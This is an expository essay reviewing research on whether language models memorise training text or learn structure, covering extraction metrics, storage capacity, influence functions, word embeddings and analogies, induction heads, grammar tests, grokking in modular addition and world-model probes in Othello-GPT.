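Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can generate a piece of training text without having memorised it. They point out that a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string, and that a model that can add may correctly answer a sum it has never seen.

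Whether a passage counts as copied depends partly on the length of the match. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). Anyone writing about a kitchen might write "two cups on the table", so a five-word match like that is no evidence of where the phrase came from.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) also run the same test on text written after the model's training ended, which the model cannot have memorised. If the model does equally well on both, its success on the training text is not evidence that it memorised that text. In the simplest case, a capable assistant asked to repeat a passage supplied in the prompt succeeds whether or not it has seen the passage in training.

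Formally, they score a passage s by how probable the model makes it, score N comparable new passages in the same way and calculate

p-value(s) = (1 + number of new passages that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

A small p-value means hardly any new text is as predictable as s. With 5,000 new passages, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%.

Their results for OLMo 2 32B depended heavily on the length of the text tested. When the model always chose its most probable token, it reproduced the next ten tokens of 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training text. It did the same for about 1.8% of passages from articles dated after its training, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the rate for training passages fell to 0.74%. Only one of the 5,000 later passages matched, and it contained text that had been in the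 training data.

The researchers tested individual books by comparing each one with a later book by the same author. They removed older quotations from the later book, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe, and used the probability of its most probable remaining passage as the threshold for memorisation. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, and 55.6% still passed when they raised the threshold by a factor of 100,000. A single later book is a rough control, since it may happen to be less predictable than the earlier one. Still, only one passage in the thriller *Killer Instinct* passed, so the method does not find memorisation everywhere.

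Much of this memorised text would never appear in practice. The highest threshold was a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts a second, a passage with that probability would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of appearing once. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest reserving "extractable memorisation" for passages that beat the comparison text and can be obtained with a realistic number of attempts.

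This answers the objection from Morris and colleagues for long passages. A model can be coaxed into producing strings it never saw, including new text, so coaxing raises the threshold that any passage must meet to count as copied.

Exact matching has the opposite fault of missing copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to five token edits in a 50-token continuation, so that a stray space beside a dash no longer hid a match. It also counted any continuation that the model would produce with a probability of at least 0.1%, not just the most likely one. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the share of passages counted as memorised rose from 0.61% to 2.57%. The stricter method had missed three quarters of these cases, but nearly all the passages did not count as memorised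 even under the looser one. On articles written after the model's training, the rate stayed near zero.

### How much a model can store

Another approach is to ask how much text would fit inside a model at all. Morris and colleagues measure this in bits, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents what one could predict without having seen the particular text:

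memorised bits(x) = log₂ max{p_model(x), p_ref(x)} − log₂ p_ref(x)

Suppose someone picks a token at random from a list of 1,024. Without further information, the right token has a probability of 1/1,024, which corresponds to 10 bits. If a trained model gives it a probability of 1/2, only one bit of uncertainty remains, and the model has memorised the other nine. For ordinary text, the model is compared with a larger one trained on much more data. This excludes general knowledge, so 2 × 2 = 4 doesn't count as memorised if the larger model predicts it equally well.

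Researchers measured the most a model can memorise by training models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can improve only by memorising them. As they added more strings, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

This figure implies that Llama 3.1 405B can store about 1.5 trillion bits, or about a tenth of a bit for each of its more than 15 trillion training tokens. Recording the text exactly would take more, about 0.15 bits per token, even if general knowledge of language gave every correct token a probability of 0.9. The calculation is rough because web text contains many duplicates and the capacities in Morris and colleagues' table come from models with at most 7 million parameters.

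Two other estimates are lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels and arrived at about 0.78. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. The number evidently depends on the model and on what it has to store, but the lower estimates leave even less room for the training text.

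This puts numbers on Søgaard's remark that a model lacks the memory to store all its training text. It is consistent with the Harry Potter result, because 1.5 trillion bits is about 180 gigabytes, enough for the plain text of several hundred thousand novels. A model can store many passages word for word and still have to handle most of its training text in a way that takes less memory. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more real text than they could store, the models memorised less about individual samples and relied more on reusable patterns.

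### Which documents an answer depends on

Suppose a model correctly calculates (7 − 4) × 7 = 21. It may have learned this from a page containing that exact calculation, or from pages that show how to work with brackets. Searching the training text for "21" would not show which, because the number appears on many pages that had no effect on this answer.

The ideal experiment would remove one document from the training text, train the model again and see whether the answer became less probable. Repeating this for millions of documents would cost far too much. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model instead:

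I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and x is a training document. The term ∇L(x, θ) describes how changes to the parameters would affect the model's loss on that document, and ∇f(θ) describes how they would affect f, which can be the logarithm of the answer's probability. The document has a positive influence if the changes that lower its loss also make the answer more likely. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss on the training text as a whole curves in each direction. Dividing by it accounts for how much each change would damage the model's other predictions.

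In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one and the slope of a line for both. For every question, they ranked the same 5 million documents from the training text by their estimated influence on the model's answer.

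They reasoned that if a model looks up its answers, each answer should depend heavily on the few documents that contain it, and those documents should differ from question to question. If the model instead applies a general method, answers that use the same method should each depend slightly on many documents, and mostly on the same ones.

The factual questions fitted the first description. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. Answers to reasoning questions almost never appeared in the top 500, even when they were elsewhere among the 5 million documents. A document that influenced one slope calculation also tended to influence others with different numbers, and individual documents usually had less effect than they did on factual answers. For most of the slope questions, the 100 or so most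 influential documents included several that gave the procedure in code or mathematics.

Shared wording could explain some of this correlation. Questions about slopes share much of their wording as well as their method, so a document could influence all of them by making that wording more probable. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the shared wording or the shared method is responsible. Documents that set out the procedure are better evidence for the role of method, particularly those in code, which looks quite unlike a written-out solution.

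The estimates are also approximate. The calculation covers only some of the model's parameters, treats the layers as independent and largely ignores the effect of later training. The 5 million documents contain 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining text, so the sample could miss an influential page that has the exact answer. Ruis and colleagues checked the method on a model's later training data. They removed the documents that it ranked as most influential and trained the model again. The model's accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random, which suggests that the rankings pick out documents that matter.

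If the results hold, "retrieval" describes many factual answers well but not these calculations. Applying a learned procedure to new numbers takes more than joining fragments of the pages that describe it, because the result has to depend on the numbers in the right way. A defender of the recombination view can fairly reply that people wrote down the procedures long before the model used them, but schoolchildren also learn to calculate slopes from a textbook.

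## How do associations between words become structure?

Results from Ruis and colleagues suggest that language models learn procedures from text. For a program that starts out knowing no language, text is only a record of which words people put near which others. Linguists were already asking in the 1950s how much information such a record contains.

### Counting neighbours

Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words with different meanings tend to occur in different surroundings. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". This idea is called the distributional hypothesis. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) states it as the claim that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Someone who reads "She poured the drellin over ice" and "Two glasses of drellin gave him a headache" can tell that drellin is probably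 an alcoholic drink. A program that counts which words appear near each other can at least detect that "drellin" shares neighbours with "whisky".

Raw counts are a poor measure of association, because "the" occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [#(w, c) × N / (#(w) × #(c))]

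Here #(w, c) is the number of times that word w occurs near context word c, #(w) and #(c) are the totals for each, and N is the total number of pairs. Take these invented counts:

| | throne | farm | his | her | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| queen | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| man | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| woman | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| total | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

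By chance, each pair would occur 20 × 20 / 80 = 5 times. "King" occurs near "throne" 8 times, so their PMI is log₂(8/5), or 0.68. It occurs near "farm" only twice, which gives log₂(2/5), or −1.32. Every cell has one of these two values.

Factoring the table means finding a short list of numbers for each word and each context, so that multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives back the PMI. Three numbers each are enough here:

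| Word | Vector | Context | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1, 1) | throne | (−0.32, 1, 0) |
| queen | (1, 1, −1) | farm | (−0.32, −1, 0) |
| man | (1, −1, 1) | his | (−0.32, 0, 1) |
| woman | (1, −1, −1) | her | (−0.32, 0, −1) |

For "king" and "throne", the sum is −0.32 + 1 + 0 = 0.68, as it should be. The second number in each word's vector separates royalty from commoners and the third separates men from women, although the table only contains counts. Other solutions exist, including rotated versions of this one, so a computer might not put royalty and gender in separate positions.

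With a real vocabulary, factoring also compresses the table. Levy and Goldberg counted neighbours for 189,533 words in the English Wikipedia, which makes a table of about 36 billion cells. Storing a vector of 500 numbers for every word and every context takes about 190 million numbers. These vectors cannot reproduce every cell, so they keep the strongest patterns and lose much of the rest.

The best-known program for making word vectors, word2vec, never builds such a table. It goes through a text and adjusts two vectors so that their product x is high if the pair really occurs and low if the program has drawn the second word at random. Levy and Goldberg showed that this amounts to factoring. With k random words for every real one, real occurrences push x up with a force of #(w, c) × σ(−x), and random ones push it down with a force of k × #(w) × #(c) / N × σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The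 two forces balance when

x = PMI(w, c) − log k

with both logarithms now to base e. So, given long enough vectors, word2vec arrives at the PMI table shifted by a constant.

In practice the vectors are too short for this, and it matters which approximation a program finds. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved the training of a slightly simplified word2vec exactly. It learns one direction at a time, starting with the strongest pattern in the counts. On Wikipedia, the first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. The solution also shows which table the program factors:

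M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

This is close to PMI for most pairs, but it never falls below −2, whereas PMI goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together. On a standard analogy test, vectors from factoring M directly scored 66.3%, compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Vectors from factoring plain PMI scored 8.4%, because most of their capacity went into reproducing the extreme values of rare pairs.

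These results complicate the dispute between the recombination view and the structure view. Word2vec uses only co-occurrence, as the recombination view says language models do, yet it arranges words by topic and attribute. This arrangement was already present in the co-occurrence counts, and compression reveals it.

### King minus man plus woman

In the invented example, king − man + woman = (1, 1, 1) − (1, −1, 1) + (1, −1, −1) = (1, 1, −1), which is the vector for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so gender corresponds to a constant direction.

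Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why real text should produce something similar. They treat a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and assume that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. The chance of two words occurring together is then a product with one factor for each attribute, and the logarithm in PMI turns the product into a sum:

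PMI(i, j) = Σₖ log Pₖ(aₖ(i), aₖ(j))

Here aₖ(i) records whether word i has attribute k, and Pₖ is that attribute's effect on how often the two words appear together. Changing only a word's gender changes only one term of the sum, by an amount that does not depend on whether the word is royal. In tests on Wikipedia, vectors built from the logarithm solved more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratio, as the theory predicts. Because the attributes affect thousands of other words, the theory also explains why analogies still work when researchers delete every co-occurrence of the pairs involved, such as "king" with "queen". *Analogies Explained (2019)* derives the same arithmetic from PMI but includes explicit error terms because real words rarely differ in exactly one respect.

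This regularity is much less tidy than the famous example suggests. The standard test excludes the three input words from the possible answers. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) allowed them and found that the word nearest to the result was the starting word in 93% of cases, as if king − man + woman gave "king". *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) found that accuracy on the standard test fell from 74% to 21% without the exclusion. The exclusion also produced some well-known examples of prejudice in word vectors. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the usual program answers "nurse" because it cannot answer "doctor", which the unrestricted version returns. Nissim and colleagues still think that word vectors contain human biases, but consider analogies a bad way to measure them.

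Suppose the steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" are equally long. If you start at "king" and take the first step, you end up nearer to "queen" than to "king" only if the two steps point within 60° of each other. The angle is usually wider, so the arithmetic fails, and *Analogies minus analogy test (2020)* concludes that the steps are too dissimilar to support it. But in a space of 300 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always within 10° of a right angle, so steps that are 70° apart are still far more similar than random directions would be.

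Linzen also tried ignoring the first pair of words and choosing the nearest neighbour of a word like "banana". For plurals, this was right 70% of the time, and taking the step in the wrong direction was right 45% of the time. Averaged over all categories, the full method scored 60% and the nearest-neighbour method 24%, so the direction does help. Karkada and colleagues describe the steps for a given relation as a shared signal plus noise, and found that models complete analogies better for relations with a stronger signal. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the method also does worse when the words in the analogy are less similar.

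### Why the months form a circle

Attributes such as gender divide words into two groups, but months follow each other in a cycle. When researchers plot language models' vectors for the months along the two directions in which they vary most, the months lie in order around a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to the fact that how often two months occur together in text, relative to chance, depends mainly on the time between them. April and May, for example, occur together about as often, relative to chance, as October and November.

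Factoring a table with this symmetry always gives waves. The strongest pair of waves assigns month m the numbers

(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

which are the coordinates of an hour mark on a clock face. The product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them: 0.87 for neighbouring months, 0 for months a quarter of a year apart and −1 for January and July. Faster waves with smaller amplitudes add ripples to the circle. For years of history, which do not repeat, the same mathematics gives an open curve. Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted shapes with vectors from Wikipedia and with internal activity in a large language model, and found close agreement.

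They then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia table, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the time of year affects how often many words occur near each month. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the words for the numbers one to seventeen were not.

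The circle is a summary of word counts, as a defender of the recombination view could point out. The counts have this shape because the people who wrote the text live through seasons, so the summary carries information about the year as well as wording. The proofs apply to word vectors, not to transformers, which learn from word order and longer contexts. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction (2025)* extends this kind of analysis to next-token prediction, again in a simplified model.

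To test whether a language model also uses such a direction, researchers have to intervene on it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a study in which the company Anthropic found millions of directions in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to particular subjects. One responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input named it in English, described it in another language or showed a picture of it. When the researchers fixed this direction's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about the direction's everyday role because the setting was far outside the normal range.

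### From word vectors to context

Like "bat", the word "May" starts out with one vector for two meanings. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the months' vectors became more circular from layer to layer. Attention makes this possible. From each token's vector, an attention head computes three new ones: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to an earlier token j depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

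weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens that i can draw on. The weighted sum of the values then changes the vector of token i. Training sets the rules for computing queries, keys and values, but the weights themselves are new for every text.

Two heads in different layers can carry out a simple procedure together. Take the text "Dr Blenkin opened the door. A patient greeted Dr", and suppose that "Blenkin" is one token.

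1. In an early layer, a head gives nearly all its weight to the token just before the current one. It adds to the vector for "Blenkin" the information that "Dr" came before it.
2. In a later layer, a second head, the induction head, works on the final "Dr". Its query matches the keys of tokens that came after an earlier "Dr", so most of its weight goes to "Blenkin".
3. The value from "Blenkin" raises the score of that token, and the model predicts it as the next word.

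This procedure copies from the current text, so it would work equally well for a name that never followed "Dr" in training, for which an n-gram table has no count. The model has learned to predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text, whatever A and B are. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, in which induction heads appeared abruptly early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. The timing alone is weak evidence that the heads caused the improvement, but when Olsson's team disabled them in small models, most of that ability disappeared.

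### Do language models learn grammar?

Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that no statistical model could capture grammar. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not, but he expected any statistical model to reject both because presumably nobody had ever uttered either. That is true of a model that only records whole sentences, but a model that has learned which classes of word follow which can tell the two apart.

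*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) explains why simply comparing the probabilities of sentences is not a fair test either. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" only 2⁻⁵⁵, because the grammatical sentence has rarer words. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in a single word, such as "are" or "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", where the bigram model failed.

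GPT-2 prefers the correct verb in almost all cases of this kind, while people produce it in about 85% of similar sentences. Experimenters can rule out counts of longer word sequences as the explanation by putting more words between the subject and the verb. In 2018, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues also removed clues from meaning by replacing the words in real sentences with random words of the same grammatical class, which produced nonsense like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." Neural networks of an older type than transformers still chose the right verb far more often than chance, though less often than in the original sentences.

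Futrell and Mahowald report that a simple n-gram model does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a widely used set of sentence pairs for testing grammar, though not as well as a neural model. Success on those parts is therefore limited evidence that a model has learned structure. Experiments that control the training text give stronger evidence. Kanishka Misra and Mahowald removed every example of one rare construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from the text they used to train models. The models still preferred the construction to scrambled versions such as "a five beautiful days". They did less well when the researchers also removed related phrases such as "a few days", which suggests that they had pieced the rare pattern together from more common ones.

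Others have looked for grammar inside the models. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", a grammatical tree joins "keys" directly to "rust", although "cabinet" is the nearer noun. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found in 2019 that, after one fixed linear transformation, the squared distance between two words' vectors roughly matched the number of steps between them in such a tree. The vectors therefore contain information about the tree, and the agreement tests show that the models get the verb right, but neither result alone proves that the models use the tree to do so.

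### Impossible languages

More recently, Chomsky and two coauthors objected in a 2023 newspaper essay that language models learn too much, because they learn languages that humans can't as easily as ones that humans can. No known human language, for example, forms a question by reversing the whole sentence or marks a verb by counting a fixed number of words. If models learn both kinds of language equally easily, their success with English would be little evidence of what makes English learnable for children. Futrell and Mahowald compare this argument to a complaint about epicycles, the circles upon circles of Ptolemy's astronomy. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path across the sky, so a good fit doesn't explain why planets move as they do.

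Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested the claim in 2024. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on ordinary English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words. In another, a marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural came four words after the verb, as in "She polish the old brass lamp S every week". The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions and predicted the marker better when it came directly after the verb.

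Shuffling is a weak test, since it destroys the local patterns that even a bigram model depends on. The marker experiment is more interesting because it keeps most of the word order. But the linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that it compares two rules about position, with distances of zero and four. Human languages have rules about phrases, such as the whole subject "the keys to the cabinet", and the experiment did not compare counting with such a rule.

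Later studies disagree. Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained models on 12 languages in 2025 and found that the models could largely, though not perfectly, separate real languages from impossible variants. Imry Ziv and colleagues used more languages and more kinds of alteration, and reported that GPT-2 usually learned a language and its impossible counterpart equally easily. The evidence does not support the strong claim that these models have no preferences among languages, but it does not show that their preferences match children's.

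Futrell and Mahowald think language models prove that a learner can acquire a good deal of grammar from examples without built-in rules, though they do not regard the models as a theory of language or a replacement for linguistics. Their critics reply that the models see vastly more text than any child or still lack key properties of human grammar. Both replies concern how closely the models resemble people. A model that learned the four-word marker perfectly would be unlike a child, but it would still have learned a rule that no table of neighbouring words contains. The dispute over impossible languages therefore does not decide between the recombination view and the structure view.

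### A network that learns to add

In a large language model, it is hard to tell where stored examples end and rules begin. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues followed the full change from one to the other in a small transformer. They trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Each number was an arbitrary token to the network, and nothing in the input indicated that 51 comes after 50. The researchers trained the network repeatedly on about 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and held back the rest as a test.

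Judging by the network's answers alone, training had two phases. Within about 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network answered nearly all of them correctly but failed on sums held back from training, as a lookup table would. Little seemed to happen for thousands of passes. Between roughly 9,400 and 14,000 passes, it began to answer the held-back sums correctly too. Researchers call this delayed change grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone first noticed it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

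To find out what had changed, Nanda's team analysed the trained weights. The network turns each number a into a position on a circle, much like the months:

cos(ωa), sin(ωa), with ω = 2πk/113

The whole number k sets how many times the circle goes round as a runs from 0 to 112. Going all the way round changes nothing, so 150 and 37 have the same position, and remainders need no separate step. The attention heads and the network's next layer then combine the two inputs according to the school formulas

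cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc) = cos(ω(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder.

A single circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the right answer to the sum 100 + 50, which is 37, scores 1, and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the results. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4, because a wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on another.

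The researchers checked this account in several ways. The weights that turn numbers into vectors consisted almost entirely of a few waves, a pattern that a lookup table would not have had. The formula for the scores accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's real scores. Removing the five frequencies from the output ruined performance, while removing everything else left it intact or slightly improved it.

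The same intervention at earlier points in training showed that the jump in test results followed a gradual change. The circles had been forming since soon after the network memorised the training sums. As they formed, the network relied less and less on memorised answers, although its answers to the training sums stayed the same. Training included weight decay, which steadily pushes parameters towards smaller values. Storing thousands of separate sums takes larger parameters than five circles do, so once the circles worked, weight decay removed most of what the network had memorised, and its answers to new sums became correct.

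Training on examples alone can turn a network that has memorised answers into one that computes them, even though nothing in the training specifies a method. This refutes the general claim that networks trained to predict tokens can only store and reassemble their examples. It also shows that whether a network is memorising answers or computing them can depend on when in training it is examined.

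However, the conditions were unusually favourable. The task had one exact rule, and the network was trained on nearly a third of all possible inputs, thousands of times over. A language model is trained on a tiny share of possible texts, most of them only a few times, and no single formula generates those texts. Nanda's team could also recognise the algorithm because its mathematics was familiar, but for most of what a language model does, researchers have no known formula to look for.

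Even for this task, the algorithm depends on details of the network. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that modest changes to the design and training settings can lead to a different method that also uses circles. Large models may use yet another method. In a study that Karkada and colleagues cite, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that the language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to answer cyclic questions, such as which month comes five months after November, though large models could in principle turn the circle of months by five steps.

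## Do language models represent the situations that texts describe?

Suppose a story reads, "Ann put the letter in the drawer. Later, Tom moved it to the shelf." A reader can infer that the drawer no longer holds the letter. A language model might get the letter's location right by keeping an internal record of where things are and updating it as the story goes on. Or it might just favour the last place mentioned, which works here but would fail if the next sentence described an empty cupboard.

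A world model is an internal record of a situation and how that situation changes. In 2021, Bender and colleagues denied that a language model's text is based on any model of the world. To test this claim, researchers have to look inside a trained model.

### Probes and interventions

To find out whether a language model's vectors contain some piece of information, such as the letter's location, researchers collect vectors from many texts and label each one with the right answer. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

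p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the vector and W is a table of weights that the researchers adjust while the language model stays fixed. If the probe gives correct answers for new texts, the information is present in x. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas applied probes to language models that had processed short texts about changing situations, and could partly recover the current properties of the objects described.

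A probe may succeed by working out the situation itself, even if the model doesn't represent it. A list of chess moves determines the position on the board, so a powerful probe could learn to work out the position from vectors that recorded only the moves. One control is to train the same probe on a network with random parameters. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another for probes that identify parts of speech. They assigned each word a random part of speech and trained a second probe to predict these labels. The model can't have represented random labels, so any accuracy the second probe reaches comes from its own learning.

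Information can also be present in a model without affecting its output. You might be able to guess a car's age from its paint, but the engine runs the same whatever the colour. Researchers therefore intervene: they change the vector and check whether the output changes as predicted. In the simplest case, they add a multiple of a direction d that the probe has identified:

x′ = x + αd

If d stands for "the letter is on the shelf", adding d should make the model answer "shelf" even when the text describes the letter as being elsewhere.

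### A network trained on Othello games

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed many times, but a game transcript lists only the squares where the players put their discs.

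Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games of Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The network received no rules and no picture of the board, yet the move it rated most probable was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also trained a network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised transcripts.

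They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer, compared with at least 25.4% for a network with random parameters. Linear probes had error rates above 20% even on the trained network.

The researchers intervened by adjusting the network's activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They then counted the network's errors on the altered board, including both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. It averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. They repeated the test with boards that no legal game can produce, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network could not have memorised suitable moves for these boards, so this is good evidence that it works out legal moves from its record of the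 discs.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why linear probes had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Suppose it represents the current player's discs as +1 and the opponent's as −1. A black disc is then +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A linear probe applies the same weight to that number on every turn, so it cannot identify the disc as black on both players' turns, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can combine the number with whose turn it is.

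A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". Adding the probe's directions to the network's vectors could change a disc's owner or remove a disc. The resulting moves contained an average of 0.10 errors after a change of owner and 0.02 after a removal. A linear probe can do little calculation, so its high accuracy makes it less likely that the earlier probe had worked out the board itself.

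The finding holds for more than one network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves at once. It cannot start with the opening position and update it after every move, as a simple Othello program would, because a game can have 60 moves and the network can perform successive steps only across its eight layers.

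Researchers who later examined the network's internals found evidence that it does this with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, B4 probably now belongs to that player. Each rule is often right but can be wrong, and the network adds up the results of many rules. The researchers could not rule out that it also contains a single general method, but their best guess was that it has only the rules.

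Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network does not rely only on its record of the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often identifies the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board becomes readable. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a rougher method may be good enough. The network still uses its record of the board at this stage, since interventions on late positions also changed its moves correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors.

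The network's local rules compute who owns which squares, which the transcript does not contain, and their results feed into a record that the network uses to choose moves. A defender of the recombination view could say that it predicts a collection of local rules, but these rules differ from a table of which moves usually follow which. They also fall short of a general understanding of Othello, in which one rule about trapped discs applies everywhere. One reply is that a network with few layers may have no better option, because a general rule applied to every square at once takes up space for each square anyway.

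### A robot that the model never observes

Bender and Koller allowed that the model in their Java example might learn from tests written into the code, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tried a similar experiment with a model that had not been equipped to do this.

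The programs control a robot on an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles. The robot can move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker or put one down. Each training text showed five grids before a program ran and the same five grids afterwards, followed by the program. The texts never showed what happened in between. After training on 500,000 examples, a transformer with 350 million parameters wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

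Jin and Rinard then used probes to read the robot's position, its direction, and whether it faced an obstacle at each step of the program the model was writing. To check whether the probes had themselves learned to run the programs, they changed the meanings of the commands and trained new probes to predict the robot's state under the new meanings. In one version they swapped left and right, and in another they changed all five commands, so that "turn right", for example, meant "move forward". If the model's vectors contain only a list of commands, probes should work equally well with the original and new meanings.

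| Type of probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The original meanings were easiest to read every time, which suggests that the model represents something about what the robot is doing. The last column probably exaggerates the difference. Under the original meanings, picking up or putting down a marker leaves the robot's position and direction unchanged, but in the last version every command turns or moves it, so there is more to keep track of. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison, and it gives a gap of 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points. This comparison may understate the difference, because a probe could read the robot's true path from the model and reflect it.

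The probes' accuracy and the model's ability to write correct programs rose together during the second half of training, but this is a correlation. Jin and Rinard did not change the model's representation of the robot's position to see whether the model would write a different next command, so their study is better evidence that the model contains the information than that it uses it.

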